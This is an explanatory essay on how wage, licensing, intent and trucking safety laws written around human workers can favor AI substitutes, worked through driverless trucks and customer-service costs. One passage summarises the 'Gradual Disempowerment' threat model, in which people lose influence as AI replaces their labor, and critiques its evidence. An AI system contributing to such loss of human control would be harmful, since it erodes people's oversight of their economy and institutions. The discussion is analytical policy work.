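# How laws written around people can favor AI substitutes

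## What it means for a law to be written around people

Many laws assume that a human being is involved. A minimum-wage law applies when a firm employs a worker, a consent rule applies when a filmmaker records an actor or a scientist studies a volunteer, and much of criminal law applies when someone means to do wrong. For most of legal history, nobody had to state this assumption because only people could do these things.

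Buyers can now often choose an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or something it produces, instead of a person's work or presence. A law written around people may not apply to such an *AI substitute*. A company that employs fifty people to answer customer calls owes them wages, overtime pay and a safe workplace. If it uses software instead, it owes the software none of this and pays the supplier whatever their contract requires. *The gap* is the difference between the legal duties on a person's work and those on an AI substitute for it. Sometimes the gap favors AI by making it cheaper or less restricted, and sometimes it favors people.

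### The parts of a legal duty

A legal duty has a trigger, the fact that makes it apply. It has a bearer, who must carry it out, and usually a protected person, whom it is meant to benefit. With the minimum wage, the trigger is employment, the bearer is the employer and the protected person is the worker.

In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld (1913) called triggers "operative facts", meaning facts that suffice to create or end a legal relation. His example was a contract between A and B. The first fact he listed, without comment, was that each party is a human being. Both must also be of age, A must make an offer that B accepts, and A must not have withdrawn the offer or lied about something important. Hohfeld also treated rights and duties as two ends of one relation. If a worker has a right to wages, some employer has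 a duty to pay them. Without a worker, nobody holds the right, so the employer has no such duty.

Who counts as a bearer or a protected person matters when someone sues over a broken statute. Under the Montana Supreme Court's decision in *Stipe v. First Interstate Bank* (2008), a breach counts as negligence in itself if the plaintiff shows that the defendant violated the statute, that the legislature enacted it to protect a specific class of people, that the plaintiff belongs to that class, that the injury is of the kind the legislature wanted to prevent, and that the legislature meant to regulate people in the defendant's position. Charles and Doris Stipe, ranchers who had defaulted on their loans, complained that their bank had sold their repossessed cattle and then failed to file a notice giving up its claim. They lost because they could show no damage. Two justices added that the claim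 would have failed anyway, because the filing rule existed to protect the livestock market and the state's Department of Livestock, not ranchers selling cattle. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of US injury law, likewise limits the rule to victims "within the class of persons the statute is designed to protect."

The person a law protects may not be the person who does the work. If software takes over a payroll clerk's job, there is no longer a worker in that job for the minimum wage to protect. But if software takes over a doctor's diagnosis, the patient still needs the protection that a licensing law was meant to provide, even though that law may no longer apply.

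### Three ways a duty can lapse

A *duty tied to a person* is an obligation that arises only when someone employs, licenses, depicts or studies a human being, or when a court finds that a human being intended something. The simplest case in which such a duty doesn't arise is when no worker is employed. The Fair Labor Standards Act, the main US wage-and-hour law, defines "person" broadly to include partnerships and corporations (GovInfo), so a company can be an employer. But it defines an "employee" as "any individual employed by an employer" (OpenJurist). A firm that runs its night shift entirely on software employs no one on that shift, so it owes no minimum wage for it.

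A duty can also lapse because no real person is depicted or studied. The Trump administration's AI framework calls for protecting workers' names, images and likenesses, which labor scholars expect to help entertainment unions at the bargaining table, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*. Such protection can cover a *digital replica*, an AI-made likeness or voice of an identifiable real person. A *synthetic performer*, an AI-made human figure not recognizable as anyone, depicts no real person, so a studio that casts one has nobody to ask for consent. Likewise, a market researcher who questions simulated respondents has no volunteers who need to consent.

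Other duties depend on a human actor who holds a license or forms an intention. A state that forbids any *person* to practice a trade without a license may leave software free to practice it. Intention raises a harder problem. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin point out that freedom of speech, copyright and criminal law often make liability depend on what the actor meant. They write that today's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) do not have intentions in the way that people do, and that a rule that depends on intention "might immunize the use of AI programs from liability." For example, a salesman who knowingly lies to a customer commits fraud, but a sales program can produce the same false sentence without anyone having meant it.

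When a program replaces a worker, the duty to pay wages disappears by definition, but whether a duty that depends on intention also disappears is open to argument, case by case. The company behind the program may have intentions of its own, and courts have ways to infer them. Ayres and Balkin would rely on objective standards, which judge conduct without looking into anyone's mind. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) lists factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional under a particular legal doctrine, without making the AI a legal person. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the worry that agents will be increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if humans did them, and argues that developers should design agents to obey those laws.

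### Laws that hold AI back

If the licensing statute instead said that *only* a license holder may perform the task, it would exclude software, which cannot hold a license. The first wording allowed software, though both versions rest on the same assumption about people.

Several existing laws work against AI in this way. In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), the law professor Ryan Abbott gives the example of traffic rules that may prohibit a driverless car even where it would be safer than a human driver. Patent law usually requires a human inventor, and in 2019 Siemens reported that it could not apply for patents on several AI-generated inventions because it could not find a person who qualified as the inventor.

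Abbott's most developed example is accident law. When a person injures someone, a court generally tests for negligence by asking whether a reasonable person would have acted differently. A driver who hits a child running into the street is not liable if no reasonable driver could have stopped. When a machine causes the same injury, the law of defective products applies, and the supplier is strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Abbott argued that this makes machines more expensive to use than people and so discourages automation, which is perverse when the machine is safer. The argument is mostly economic reasoning. His evidence that liability affects the spread of technology comes from vaccines, which manufacturers developed more readily once a public fund took over their liability. He also notes a dissenting view from F. Patrick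 Hubbard, who thought in 2014 that existing law already struck an appropriate balance between innovation and compensation. Strict liability still requires a defect, so the size of the burden depends on how hard a defect is to prove.

In a single purchase, the law can favor a person in one way and an AI system in another. In *"The Reasonable Robot" tackles AI's impact on the economy*, a York University summary of his book, Abbott describes a hospital choosing between an eye doctor and an AI system that US regulators have authorized to assess certain eye diseases. The hospital pays payroll tax on the doctor's wages and none on the system. But the system's supplier carries product liability and will presumably recover some of that cost in the price. Looking at only the tax rule or only the liability rule isn't enough to tell whether the law favors the doctor or the system overall.

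### From the robot tax to the "regulatory vacuum"

Lawyers were thinking about AI replacing people well before anyone discussed it in terms of cost. Early debate about AI and law centered on what Kaminski's *The Developing Law of AI* calls the "substitution effect." Lawyers asked what should happen to accident law if software replaced the driver, or to justice if it replaced the judge. They mostly worried that old rules would produce odd results.

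Around 2018, some scholars began asking how legal rules affect the decision to replace a worker. Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018), in *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, argued that firms avoid wage taxes by automating, an unintended result of a system designed to tax labor. The labor-law scholar Cynthia Estlund, in *After Work*, made a similar point about worker protection as a whole. Whatever good these laws do for workers and society, to a single firm they are "a tax on employing human labor", and they affect its decisions to contract out work as well as to automate. Employers were contracting out work to get around employment duties long before they could buy AI. Abbott's 2020 book then generalized these cases into a principle of legal neutrality, under which the law should not discriminate between people and AI doing the same task.

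In January 2025 the idea appeared in a very different literature, on whether AI could cause humanity to lose control of its future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's labor and cooperation. If AI makes people unnecessary, they could gradually and permanently lose their influence, even if no AI seizes power. To explain why firms would replace workers, the paper names four incentives. Firms that hand decisions to AI will outcompete those that don't. AI can be copied and run around the clock, while human expertise takes years to train. Workers and firms will stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. The remaining incentive, under the heading "Governance Gaps", is the legal one.

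According to the passage, AI development may move faster than regulators can adapt, leaving human work heavily regulated and AI "relatively unconstrained". A firm that employs people must deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems "currently operate in a regulatory vacuum with few equivalent restrictions or costs." Because AI is complex and opaque, regulators may also find that their usual ways of overseeing labor do not work for it.

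The passage's only evidence is its list of four burdens on labor. It has no figures, legal case, example of a firm that automated for this reason, or citation, although the paragraphs on competition and copying both cite earlier work. It also doesn't estimate how strong the legal incentive is compared with the other three. These omissions are forgivable in a paper about the fate of civilization, but the passage cannot support a policy on its own.

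AI is still regulated, so "regulatory vacuum" is also too strong. Abbott had already noted that AI is subject to rules on privacy, security and unfair competition, some of them decades old. *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace* (2025) reports that Congress had passed no law on AI at work, and that federal agencies had mostly restated the obvious point that existing law applies to AI as to any other tool. An employer who screens job applicants with software must still obey discrimination law, because the process still involves human applicants. The duties that no longer apply are mainly those owed to workers whom software has replaced.

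Kulveit and colleagues also differ from Abbott on the cause. They attribute the problem to regulators falling behind, while Abbott attributes it to how the laws are designed. A slow regulator can catch up on AI safety standards, for example, but acting faster would not produce a minimum wage for software, since there is nobody to pay it to. Of the burdens on the list, wages and social security contributions look like problems of design, and safety standards look at least partly like a problem of delay.

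### Three claims in one argument

"The law favors AI over workers, so it is speeding up their replacement" contains three claims, and each needs different evidence. One is that the law requires more of a firm when it uses a worker than when it uses AI. Anyone can check this by reading the rules for a particular job, including those that burden AI, and comparing the firm's obligations in each case.

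The gap in legal duties must also be large enough to matter. Say a worker costs a firm *w* before any legal duties and the duties add *d*, while an equally good AI substitute costs *a* and its own legal duties add *e*. The law makes the firm choose AI only if *a* is greater than *w* and *a + e* is less than *w + d*. Suppose the worker costs $50,000 plus $10,000 of duties, and the AI service has no duties. If the service costs $55,000, the firm chooses it because of the law. At $5,000 the firm would buy it anyway, and at $70,000 it would keep the worker. Abbott holds that tax can lead firms to automate where a person would have been the better choice, yet in *The Reasonable Computer* he also wrote that computers may do people's work "at a fraction of the cost". Where that is true, the tax hardly affects the decision. The gap can also matter without any price difference, if the law forbids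 a person to do what the AI may do.

The last claim, that the gap speeds *displacement* (the loss of jobs, hours or pay by people whose tasks go to machines), does not follow even from a large gap. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulated labor market in which AI workers compete with humans for openings. When the cost of running an AI worker rose from 70% of the human wage to 100%, AI's effect on unemployment rose from 4.1 percentage points to 9.2. When AI was cheaper, firms expanded to 312 positions, compared with 277 at equal cost, and people filled some of the extra positions. At equal cost, AI still took 38% of the jobs because each AI worker applied to five firms per period, while each human applied to about one. This is only a simulation, and the result depends on firms growing when labor gets cheaper, which a firm with a fixed amount of work would not do.

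## How to find the gap in a rule, with truck driving as the example

Finding the gap for a particular job is easier if one reads the rules in a fixed order. These five questions, applied to one rule at a time, turn up most of what matters:

1. Which words trigger the duty?
2. Whom does the duty protect, and from what?
3. Does that harm remain when AI does the task?
4. What other law binds the AI's maker or user?
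5. How much does the difference cost per unit of work?

Long-distance trucking in the United States is a good test case because the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates drivers in detail and some trucks already run with nobody in the cab. One operator, Aurora, had 109 heavy trucks in April 2026 and expected to have more than 200 automated ones by the end of the year, according to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026).

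The best-known rule limits driving hours. After 10 consecutive hours off duty, a driver may drive for at most 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting work, and must then take another 10 hours off.

### Whether the hours limits reach a truck with no driver

A trucking company may not let "any driver" it uses exceed the limits on driving hours. Federal rules define a driver as a person who operates a commercial vehicle. On a plain reading, a truck that drives itself has no driver, so the limits don't apply to it.

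In 2017, FMCSA's official position was that "a trained commercial driver must be behind the wheel at all times", according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *FMCSA Takes First Step in Regulating Automated Driving for Trucks and Buses*. On that view, a driverless truck was illegal. Claims Journal's *Self-Driving Semis Get Boost in U.S. Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2018) reports that in new guidance in October 2018, the Transportation Department dropped the assumption that a commercial driver is human and accepted that an AI system could be the "driver".

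That cleared the way for driverless trucks, but if the software is the driver, the rules, read literally, could require it to stop after 11 hours. That would be absurd, yet FMCSA has never finished a rule that excludes it. In *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2019), the agency asked the public which of its rules to amend, and it asked again in 2023. The 2023 notice covered only trucks at Levels 4 and 5 of the industry's automation scale, which need no human to step in. At lower levels, the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported, a licensed person must still sit ready at the wheel, so FMCSA saw no need to change the rules. Someone who supervises a partly automated truck is therefore still subject to every hours limit.

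By September 2026 the agency was still drafting. *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) lists hours of service among the questions that driverless trucks raise under the current rules.

FMCSA's actions are better evidence than what it has left unwritten. When Aurora applied to run its trucks without setting out warning devices, it asked for relief from three provisions: where to place the devices, which devices to carry, and a requirement that outside lamps burn steadily. It did not ask for relief from the hours limits, and FMCSA let the trucks run anyway. FreightWaves' *DOT moves to clear the road for self-driving trucks* describes a bill that would write into law FMCSA's interpretation that no human driver is necessary, and would exempt fully automated trucks from hours limits and drug testing. A bill in the U.S. House would give the Transportation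 Secretary until September 30, 2027 to address how the rules apply.

The proposed exemption looks more like protection against a later administration changing its mind, as the 2018 one did, than a sign that the limits apply now. The limits probably do not apply to a truck with no driver, but this depends on an interpretation, not on the text of any final rule.

### What the limits protect against

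The limits on driving hours protect drivers and other people on the road from driver fatigue. Software does not get tired, so when it drives the truck, the duty to follow the limits disappears and so does the danger of fatigue. AI diagnosis is different because the patient still needs protection.

Some of the fatigue may shift, though, to the people in remote offices who advise driverless vehicles or occasionally steer them. A worker who looks after a group of trucks through the night can get as tired as a driver, and the limits on driving hours do not obviously cover someone who only gives the truck advice. California's motor vehicle department now sets license qualifications and training requirements for remote staff, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

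Software can also fail in ways unrelated to tiredness, and the hours limits never did much to prevent those failures. Whether anything else does depends on the rest of the law.

### The other law on a driverless truck

Most of that law covers vehicles and companies, so it still applies when a truck has no driver. On September 3, 2026, the Transportation Department published a national strategy for automated vehicles that runs through 2030. Fischer (2026) stresses in a law-firm summary, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, that the strategy creates no binding obligations but leaves existing ones in force. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle makers, can still investigate defects, oversee recalls and collect crash reports. FMCSA still checks that trucking companies follow its rules and maintain their vehicles. States keep their authority over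 licensing, registration and traffic law. If an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law, NHTSA may treat the violation as evidence of a defect.

The gap is in competence testing. A person must pass a test to get a commercial license, but no federal test of that kind exists for driving software. *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Sutula and Sova, 2023), an FMCSA official's slides for a presentation, stated that there were "no Federal guardrails to provide adequate safety". In 2026 the national AV strategy promised what the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (2026) calls the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency. NHTSA was then working on an advance notice, an early step that comes before a proposed rule. This gap favors AI, and it comes from regulatory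 delay of the kind that Kulveit and colleagues described.

State law can fill part of the gap. California now requires a maker of heavy driverless trucks to complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it applies to deploy them commercially. The maker must also submit a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Until April 2026, California banned driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, so state law fully protected the human drivers of heavy trucks. The Teamsters union has sued over the new rules, arguing that the state underestimated the costs of driverless trucks, including lost jobs, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported.

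According to Fischer, the Department acknowledges in the strategy that many of its rules assume a human driver, and that applying them to a vehicle without manual controls can keep it off the road without making anyone safer. The Department plans to modernize those rules and speed up exemptions. It also promises to work with industry and labor on the transition for transportation workers, but the rules it wants to change are mainly the ones that hold automated vehicles back.

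### What ten hours off duty cost

On a 1,000-mile trip at a steady 60 miles per hour, ignoring fuel stops, a driverless truck arrives after about 17 hours. A person driving alone covers 660 miles in the first 11 hours, takes ten hours off, and needs nearly six more hours for the remaining 340 miles, so the trip takes about 27 hours. The driverless truck is ten hours faster, but the law doesn't account for all of that difference.

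Most of that time is sleep. Without the limits, a driver who stopped to sleep for seven hours would finish the trip in about 24 hours, so the rule accounts for only three of the ten hours. A driver who didn't sleep at all could match the software on this one trip, and compared with that driver the rule adds the full ten hours. But the limits exist to prevent that kind of driving, and nobody could repeat it the next day. The rested driver is the fairer comparison, because the buyer is then choosing between two trucks that are both fit to be on the road.

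To convert hours into money, suppose a parked truck costs its owner $20 an hour in loan payments, insurance and lost work, and the driver earns 70 cents a mile. These figures are made up to show the method.

| Source of the extra cost of a human driver | Per trip | Per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay | $700 | 70 cents |
| Seven hours parked for sleep | $140 | 14 cents |
| Three more hours parked because of the rule | $60 | 6 cents |

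On these assumptions, the hours limits explain about a fifteenth of the difference. The rest would remain if Congress repealed them. The difference isn't all profit for the company that automates. In *What fleets should know about autonomous trucking*, a column for fleet managers, Clark (2026) expects savings on labor, fuel and the use of each truck, but also new costs for maintenance, special equipment and repeated certification of the driving system.

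A company in a hurry can also have two drivers share a truck and take turns, so the load arrives in about 17 hours, as it would with software driving. The most a shipper would pay for the driverless truck's speed is therefore roughly the price of a second driver.

The rule adds more time to a trip when something goes wrong. The 14-hour window keeps running while a driver waits at a loading dock. On a 1,300-mile trip with no delays, a driver needs only one ten-hour rest. If the customer takes five hours to load the truck, only nine hours of driving remain in the first window, which is enough for 540 miles. After ten hours off, the driver covers another 660 miles and runs out of hours 100 miles short of the destination. The driver then has to take a second ten-hour rest, for reasons that have little to do with needing sleep.

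FMCSA is testing ways to loosen this part of the rule. In early October 2026 it published plans for collecting data from drivers in two pilot programs, which could help them deal with waiting time, congestion and the need for rest (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Rethinking the clock*). As FMCSA proposed them in 2025, one program would let drivers pause the 14-hour window for up to three hours, and the other would let them split their ten hours off more flexibly. A three-hour pause would remove the second rest from the 1,300-mile trip. Neither program would shorten the delay-free 1,000-mile trip, because both keep the 11 driving hours and the ten hours off. The pause would also make the trip less safe, since the driver in this example would finish the first day's driving 16 hours after starting work.

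### Warning triangles, where the law favored the person

Another federal rule had the opposite effect for years. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for anything but ordinary traffic, the driver must switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, put out three reflective triangles or a set of flares. Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026) gives the usual distances for the triangles: one about 10 feet and one 100 feet from the truck toward approaching traffic, and one 100 feet away in the opposite direction. Near a curve or the crest of a hill, the driver must place the warning between 100 and 500 feet away.

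The triangle rule also depends on the word "driver", but the effect is different. A truck with no driver cannot exceed the limit in the hours rule, but it has nobody on board to take the action the triangle rule requires. A truck stopped around a bend is also just as dangerous to the car behind it whether or not a person was driving, so the industry treated the duty as still in force. Aurora and Waymo, which then had a driverless-truck division, told regulators that compliance was "not feasible" without a human on board. Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) called the rule a de facto ban.

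Complying with the rule takes a human driver a few minutes on the rare occasions when the truck breaks down. A driverless truck would have to carry a person on every trip in case it broke down, which would wipe out most of the saving on labor.

In 2023 Waymo and Aurora applied for an exemption that would let driverless trucks use flashing amber beacons on the cab. In a study that Waymo paid for, 48 people on a closed test track in Virginia preferred the beacons to triangles as a sign of a stopped truck. In a second study, Aurora recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted to a truck parked beside a Texas interstate, and found that similar shares of drivers responded to beacons and to triangles, at similar distances. FMCSA received 51 comments, of which 25 supported the application, 25 opposed it and one was neutral. In December 2024 FMCSA refused the application in *Parts and Accessories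 Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), finding that the companies had described the beacons too loosely, the data were too limited to support a nationwide, industry-wide exemption, and the plan lacked controls for monitoring safety. FMCSA left them free to apply again with a narrower request.

Aurora instead sued the Transportation Department, FMCSA and the heads of both in January 2025, according to CDLLife's *Aurora granted exemption from reflective triangles for autonomous trucks*. In October 2025, under a new administration, FMCSA granted a temporary waiver, as CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* (2025) reported. During the first three months, 34 Aurora trucks drove more than 500,000 miles with no collision involving a truck stopped with its beacons on. But the beacons were on for nearly ten hours in total, far too short a time to show whether they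 prevent a rare kind of crash as well as triangles do.

FMCSA granted a five-year exemption on October 7, 2026. Its terms, described in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026), are tighter than those proposed in 2023. The beacons must have backup power, meet brightness standards and start flashing within five minutes. The trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Companies must report every year and tell FMCSA within five days about certain crashes in which the beacons were on or should have been. Other companies with Level 4 trucks can use the exemption if they notify the agency and meet the same conditions.

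The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) opposed it, arguing that the studies did not cover the range of weather, light, road and traffic conditions that trucks encounter, and that human drivers matter most when complex systems fail. Many of the 364 public comments came from truckers who agreed. One, Michael Eaton, wrote that a triangle matters for the distance at which it warns people, not only for being visible.

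Eaton's point is strongest on curves. A car at 60 miles per hour covers 100 feet in little more than a second, so on a straight road a triangle at that distance adds little to a bright light on the truck. A triangle at 500 feet adds nearly six seconds of warning, and a curve may hide the cab. Aurora and Waymo replied in 2023 that their studies had included trucks stopped after curves and beyond a hill. That only partly answers the objection, because the tests covered a few locations and the exemption covers every road on which these trucks can operate. FMCSA concluded that the studies, the test data and the new conditions together made the beacons at least as safe as triangles.

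The exemption does not cover conventional trucks, which must still use triangles. Aurora had suggested that FMCSA consider including them. Waabi, another company that develops driverless trucks, had said it was "extremely dangerous" to make drivers walk into or beside oncoming traffic to place a warning device. FMCSA itself counted not having to leave the cab as an advantage of the beacons. That reasoning applies more strongly to a truck with a driver in it. A rule that used to hold back the AI substitute now places an extra duty and some extra danger on the human driver. Changing the general rule to allow beacons on any truck would have avoided this, though FMCSA would have needed evidence on a much larger and more varied fleet.

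### Tickets with no driver to receive them

Police give a speeding ticket to the driver. When a car has no driver, speeding still endangers people, but there is no one to receive the usual penalty. California responded by shifting the duty to the manufacturer. Under a 2024 state law, AB 1777, police can send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when one of its vehicles commits a moving violation. The legislature set July 1, 2026 as the start date for these notices, and the DMV adopted the implementing regulations that April.

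A human driver who speeds pays a fine and may eventually lose a license. The DMV's announcement mentions no fine for the manufacturer, but the department can restrict the size of a company's fleet, where and in what weather it operates, and how fast its vehicles go. A company may face a lighter penalty than a person would for a single illegal turn, but it could face a much heavier one for a repeated fault, which makes some sense when every vehicle in the fleet runs the same software.

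California also added duties that human drivers don't have. Manufacturers must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. If local officials close an area during an emergency, companies must direct their vehicles to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message.

### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to count a natural human limit as a legal burden. One way to avoid it is to imagine that lawmakers repealed the rule but a person still drove the truck. Any cost that remains does not come from the rule. For example, exempting driverless trucks from drug testing would save a company the price of the tests. The crashes and missed shifts that drug use causes are also a cost of employing people, but they would exist without any testing law.

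A comparison can also easily leave out other laws that apply to the AI, because many of them cost nothing until something fails. A driver who breaks the hours limits takes one truck out of service, but a defect in driving software can lead to a recall of every truck that uses it. A company comparing the two should put some price on that risk, even though it is much harder to estimate than the cost of a rest break.

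Reading only one rule can make a driverless truck's advantage look too small or too large. The hours rules also limit drivers to 60 hours on duty in seven days or 70 in eight, depending on the company's schedule. A driver who spent all 70 hours driving at 60 miles per hour would cover 4,200 miles in eight days. A driverless truck that never stopped would cover 11,520 at that speed, or 2.7 times as many, compared with 1.6 times on the single trip. Sleep explains a smaller share of this difference than of the single-trip one, since a person who drove 14 hours every day and rested for ten would cover 6,720. But until October 2025 the advantage was worth little to a company that still had to pay someone to ride along and set out warning triangles.

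## Labor law when the work is done by software

The limits on driving hours protect everyone on the road, but most other duties employers owe protect only the worker. When software does the work, these duties can usually lapse without wronging anyone, since a program isn't harmed by running all night without overtime pay. They still add to the cost of hiring a person.

### What an employer owes

US employers must pay at least the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, or more where a state requires it, and most hourly staff earn time and a half beyond 40 hours a week. The minimum wage protects people who need a job too much to refuse bad pay, a reason that doesn't apply to software. Congress also meant overtime pay to spread work among more people. The premium in the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 gave a busy firm a reason to hire another person instead of working its staff longer. A firm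 that uses software to handle its busy season avoids the premium without hiring anyone.

Workplace safety law protects people from the dangers of their work, and those dangers usually disappear when a machine replaces the worker. If a robot cleans a chemical tank, no cleaner can suffocate in it, and the law still protects employees who work beside the robot.

In the United States, workers' compensation insurance pays an injured employee's medical bills and part of the lost wages no matter who was at fault. In exchange, the employee usually can't sue the employer. Companies don't have to buy this insurance for software, and some advertise that. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, listed "no workers compensation" among its advantages in an investor presentation, according to *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff for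 Senator Bernie Sanders. In most jobs the saving is small. Private employers paid an average of 42 cents per hour worked for this insurance in March 2026, less than 1% of the cost of employing someone, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026).

Federal law also lets employees of larger firms take up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year for a birth or a serious illness, and then return to the same or an equivalent job. Software needs no leave, and an employee on leave may lose out if the employer tries software to cover the work and decides to keep it. The right to return doesn't protect a job that the firm would have cut anyway.

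Equal-treatment law protects applicants and employees, and it stops covering work only when nobody applies for it any more. It still covers an employer's choice of which workers to replace. A company that automates the jobs of its older staff and keeps the younger ones may have to defend that choice in court.

Some duties protect people other than the worker who loses the job. Social insurance contributions pay for other people's pensions and medical care, so when software replaces a clerk, the funds lose the contributions paid on that job. This is more a problem of tax law than of labor law.

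Work authorization rules protect resident workers from competition by people the government has not admitted to the labor market. An American company must check every new hire's documents, but it has no similar duty when it buys an AI service that does the same job, including one that runs on servers abroad. So even if the rules are meant to limit competition for jobs, they do not limit competition from AI.

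The duty to bargain collectively protects workers as a group. A US employer whose staff have chosen a union must negotiate with it over pay, hours and working conditions, but doesn't have to agree to anything. Each time software replaces a worker, the union loses a member and the company can sit out a strike more easily, which weakens the bargaining position of the workers who remain.

### The hourly cost of a customer-service employee

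Customer service is a good occupation for measuring how much these duties add to the cost of employing a person, because the costs of both human workers and software are public. The median US customer-service representative earned $21.53 an hour in May 2025, and a tenth earned less than $15.27, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. The federal minimum wage therefore explains almost none of the typical wage, though state minimums above $15 may raise pay for the lowest earners.

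The Bureau's figures on benefits cover the wider group of office and administrative staff, whose wages are somewhat higher. For private employers in March 2026, an hour of their work cost the following:

| Part of the cost | Dollars per hour worked | What mainly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 25.00 | The labor market |
| Social Security, Medicare, unemployment insurance and workers' compensation | 2.56 | Law |
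| Health and other insurance | 3.98 | The employer |
| Paid leave | 2.77 | The employer |
| Overtime premiums, shift pay and bonuses | 1.06 | The employer, with some law |
| Retirement plans | 1.04 | The employer |
| Total | 36.42 | |

The law partly requires some of the costs that the table treats as the employer's choice. Federal law penalizes larger employers that offer no health coverage, and some states require paid sick leave. So $2.56 is the least that the law adds. Including all insurance raises the figure to $6.54, and including every benefit, which is certainly too much, raises it to $11.41. Employers' health insurance costs also grew 5.7% in the year to early 2026, against 3.4% for wages, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. That makes a person more expensive to hire without any change in labor law.

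Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a call-center service, AI agents included, for 3.8 cents a minute, according to its *Amazon Connect Customer Pricing*. An ordinary US phone line adds 0.22 cents a minute, so an hour of conversation with the software costs $2.41. In AWS's examples, the fee per minute is the same when an employee takes the call, so a company that already uses the service would save the employee's entire $36.42 by switching to the software. Wages make up 69% of that amount, and the costs that the law clearly requires make up 7%.

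By the earlier formula, the law changes this company's decision only if the software costs between $33.86 and $36.42 to do an hour of the employee's work. At $2.41, the company would buy the software even if Congress abolished every required contribution. Employers have other costs that the Bureau doesn't count, such as personnel departments and lawyers, but these don't change the conclusion. If legal compliance cost another $2 an hour, which is a guess, the law's share would rise to about 12%.

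Comparing prices per solved problem gives a similar result. Fin, a company that sells an AI support agent, charges 99 cents per "outcome", which usually means that the customer asked for no more help after the software's last answer. To match that price, an employee who costs $36.42 an hour would have to settle about 37 problems an hour, or about 34 if the required contributions were excluded. Hardly anyone could do either. However, this definition overstates the software's success because it also counts customers who give up in frustration.

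Other sellers charge more. Fin's *AI Customer Service Pricing Models Compared* lists Salesforce's agent at $2 a conversation, though Fin competes with Salesforce. The consultancy Gartner (2026) forecasts a cost above $3 per resolution by 2030, because data centers are getting more expensive, AI vendors will stop subsidizing their prices, and companies will give the software harder problems. At $3, the employee would need to settle about 12 problems an hour to cost no more than the software, or 11 without the contributions. Labor law could then change the decision, but only in an office where staff worked at almost exactly that speed.

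Gartner expects that by then AI will cost more than many offshore human agents. US labor law makes no difference to a company choosing between the two, because the company owes none of these duties to an offshore contractor's employees.

### Where the comparison is too simple

Software needs somebody to check it. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a trial comparing an AI sales agent with the live-chat staff of the websites using it. For each conversation, it rightly compares the employee's full hourly cost, divided by conversations per hour, with the AI's computing and monitoring costs. The trial accepts the AI as good enough if its success rate is, allowing for chance, no more than a tenth below that of the staff. A company using such a test is buying a slightly different service, and some of the price difference reflects the lower quality.

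Software also tends to get the easy problems. When Alibaba ran a field experiment with 647 customer-service workers in August 2024, its AI could resolve only certain standardized chats alone, and people handled the rest, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). Suppose a company has 100 chats that take its staff an average of ten minutes each, which costs $607 at the hourly rate above. It gives the 60 easiest, which average seven minutes, to software at 99 cents each. The other 40 then average fourteen and a half minutes, so the new bill is $411. The company has automated 60% of its chats but saved only 32% of the cost, or $196. If the law required no contributions, it would still have saved about $178. These chat times are invented, but the pattern will hold wherever software handles the quicker chats.

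*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found similar price differences in other kinds of work. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while AI agents running on two models that are now old cost $0.94 and $2.39, not counting any human checking of their work. But people who charge by the task are usually contractors, and buyers owe contractors few of the duties above, so labor law probably explains little of a price difference of tenfold or more.

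The share of labor costs that the law requires doesn't vary much between jobs either. In June 2026, legally required benefits made up 7.0% of the cost of a full-time employee in private industry and 9.1% of the cost of a part-time one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026). The Bureau is dropping workers' compensation from the survey, so anyone repeating these calculations with figures for December 2026 or later will have to add it back in.

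### Dismissal rules

A dismissal rule adds nothing to an employer's weekly costs but can make replacing a worker expensive. Most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason, though they must give notice of some large layoffs, so dismissal rules there hardly slow a switch to software. Chinese employers need a ground that the Labor Contract Law recognizes, and several have argued that AI gave them one. They usually cite Article 40(3), which applies when a major change in the "objective circumstances" behind a contract makes it impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms.

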